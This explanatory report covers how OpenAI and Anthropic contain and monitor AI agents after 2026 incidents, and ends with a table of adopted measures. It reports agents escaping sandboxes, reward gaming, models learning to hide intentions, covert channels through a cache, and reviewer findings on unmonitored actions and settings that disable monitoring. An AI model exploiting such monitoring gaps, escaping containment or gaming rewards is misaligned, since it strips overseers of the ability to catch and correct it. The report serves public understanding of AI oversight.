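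The second stage checks these training runs and coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could still issue 180 between checks.

Anthropic's new classifier acts sooner. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects better against an escape that would succeed on the first attempt. But the classifier has to decide quickly and may miss a plan whose individual steps look harmless, so it makes sense to use both kinds of monitor.

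Anthropic built a modified version for its reinforcement learning environments that is meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. OpenAI's earlier experiments had shown that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" can teach them to hide their intentions.

OpenAI also replayed the July breach with its new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied. The test shows only that staff would have received an alert, and in June they had received one and let the agents continue.

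The September incident is a better test because nobody had planned it. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to cancel it by hand. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

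### Training and safety cases

Containment is easier to maintain if the model has less reason to attack it. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments, which reward cheating or can't be solved without it, contributed to its incidents. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion that cheating in training can lead to such behavior, but all the attacks were simulated, and the company doesn't claim that cheating is the only cause.

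Developers can also undo what a model has learned by restoring an earlier copy, much as a secure reset restores hardware to a trusted state. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and restarted from a copy saved before the behavior appeared.

OpenAI wants to combine training, containment and monitoring in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines OpenAI proposed on September 29. Developers would use partly trained versions of a model to attack the sandboxes and every service the model could reach. They would also keep agents' transcripts in storage where they can't be changed, which would meet the old requirement for protected logs.

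The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". By late October, it had made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. In November, it said that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's own safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

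Most of the suspended work has resumed. By August 31, Anthropic had restarted its internal and external cybersecurity evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments remained paused. OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1. In November it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back for safety reasons.

### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also found that OpenAI's coding agents could, in principle, get around their restrictions and do anything the user running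 them could do.

Only an estimated 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. A monitor that caught 90% of the misbehavior in the traffic it read would therefore catch between 68% and 85% of all misbehavior. The share could be much lower if agents misbehaved mostly where they had found that they were not monitored.

These results describe the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the visit. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary on October 22.

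The public also knows less than the researchers do. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. The researchers expected more openness in future reviews. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

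Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. Government institutes in the US and Britain have also tested its safeguards, and Anthropic credits them with materially improving its security. But in a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar doubted that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

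Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehavior, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An honest model should report that it can't finish the exercise, while a reckless one may look for a way out of the test environment.

### Which proposals the laboratories have adopted

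The table compares the main proposals in the containment papers with what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed. Other developers may do more or less. "Not established" means the evidence does not show whether either company uses the measure.

| Proposed measure | Status | Source | Declared purpose or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and virtual machines | Adopted | OpenAI, November 2026; Anthropic, August 2026 | To contain models in training and tests |
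| Network allowlists | Adopted | Anthropic, August 2026; Diario TI, October 2026 | To limit outside connections, including DNS queries |
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Adopted by Anthropic | Anthropic, May 2025 | To prevent theft of weights |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Adopted by Anthropic | Anthropic, May 2025 | To stop customers from getting help with weapons |
| Tripwires that halt the system | Adopted | Anthropic, August 2026; Diario TI, October 2026 | To stop escapes; OpenAI's automatic halt failed in September |
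| Monitoring of reasoning | Adopted | OpenAI, August 2026; Anthropic, August 2026 | To detect unauthorized or deceptive behavior |
| Isolation between tests | Partly adopted | Engadget, October 2026 | To prevent unauthorized cooperation; agents found a channel through the cache |
| Logs that nobody can alter | Proposed by OpenAI; use not established | The Indian Express, September 2026 | To make investigations reliable |
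| Covert-channel analysis | Partly adopted by OpenAI | TechCentral.ie, October 2026 | To detect hidden communication; a search by agents cannot show that the list is complete |
| Full air gap | Partly adopted by OpenAI | Business Standard, October 2026 | To keep models off the internet; some outside connections remain |
| Secure hardware reset | Not established | None | None known |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Not established | None | None known |
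| Multiple-choice output | Not established | None | None known |
| Homomorphic encryption of the AI system | Not established | None | None known |

Laboratories may use measures that don't appear in public documents. Companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, and a laboratory might shield a room or replace a disk without announcing it.

Limiting a coding agent to multiple-choice answers or encrypting the whole system would not suit its work. Radio shielding would not interfere with an agent's work, but it would add little while the same computers still had network connections for logging and authentication. OpenAI's agents had just found flaws in such connections.
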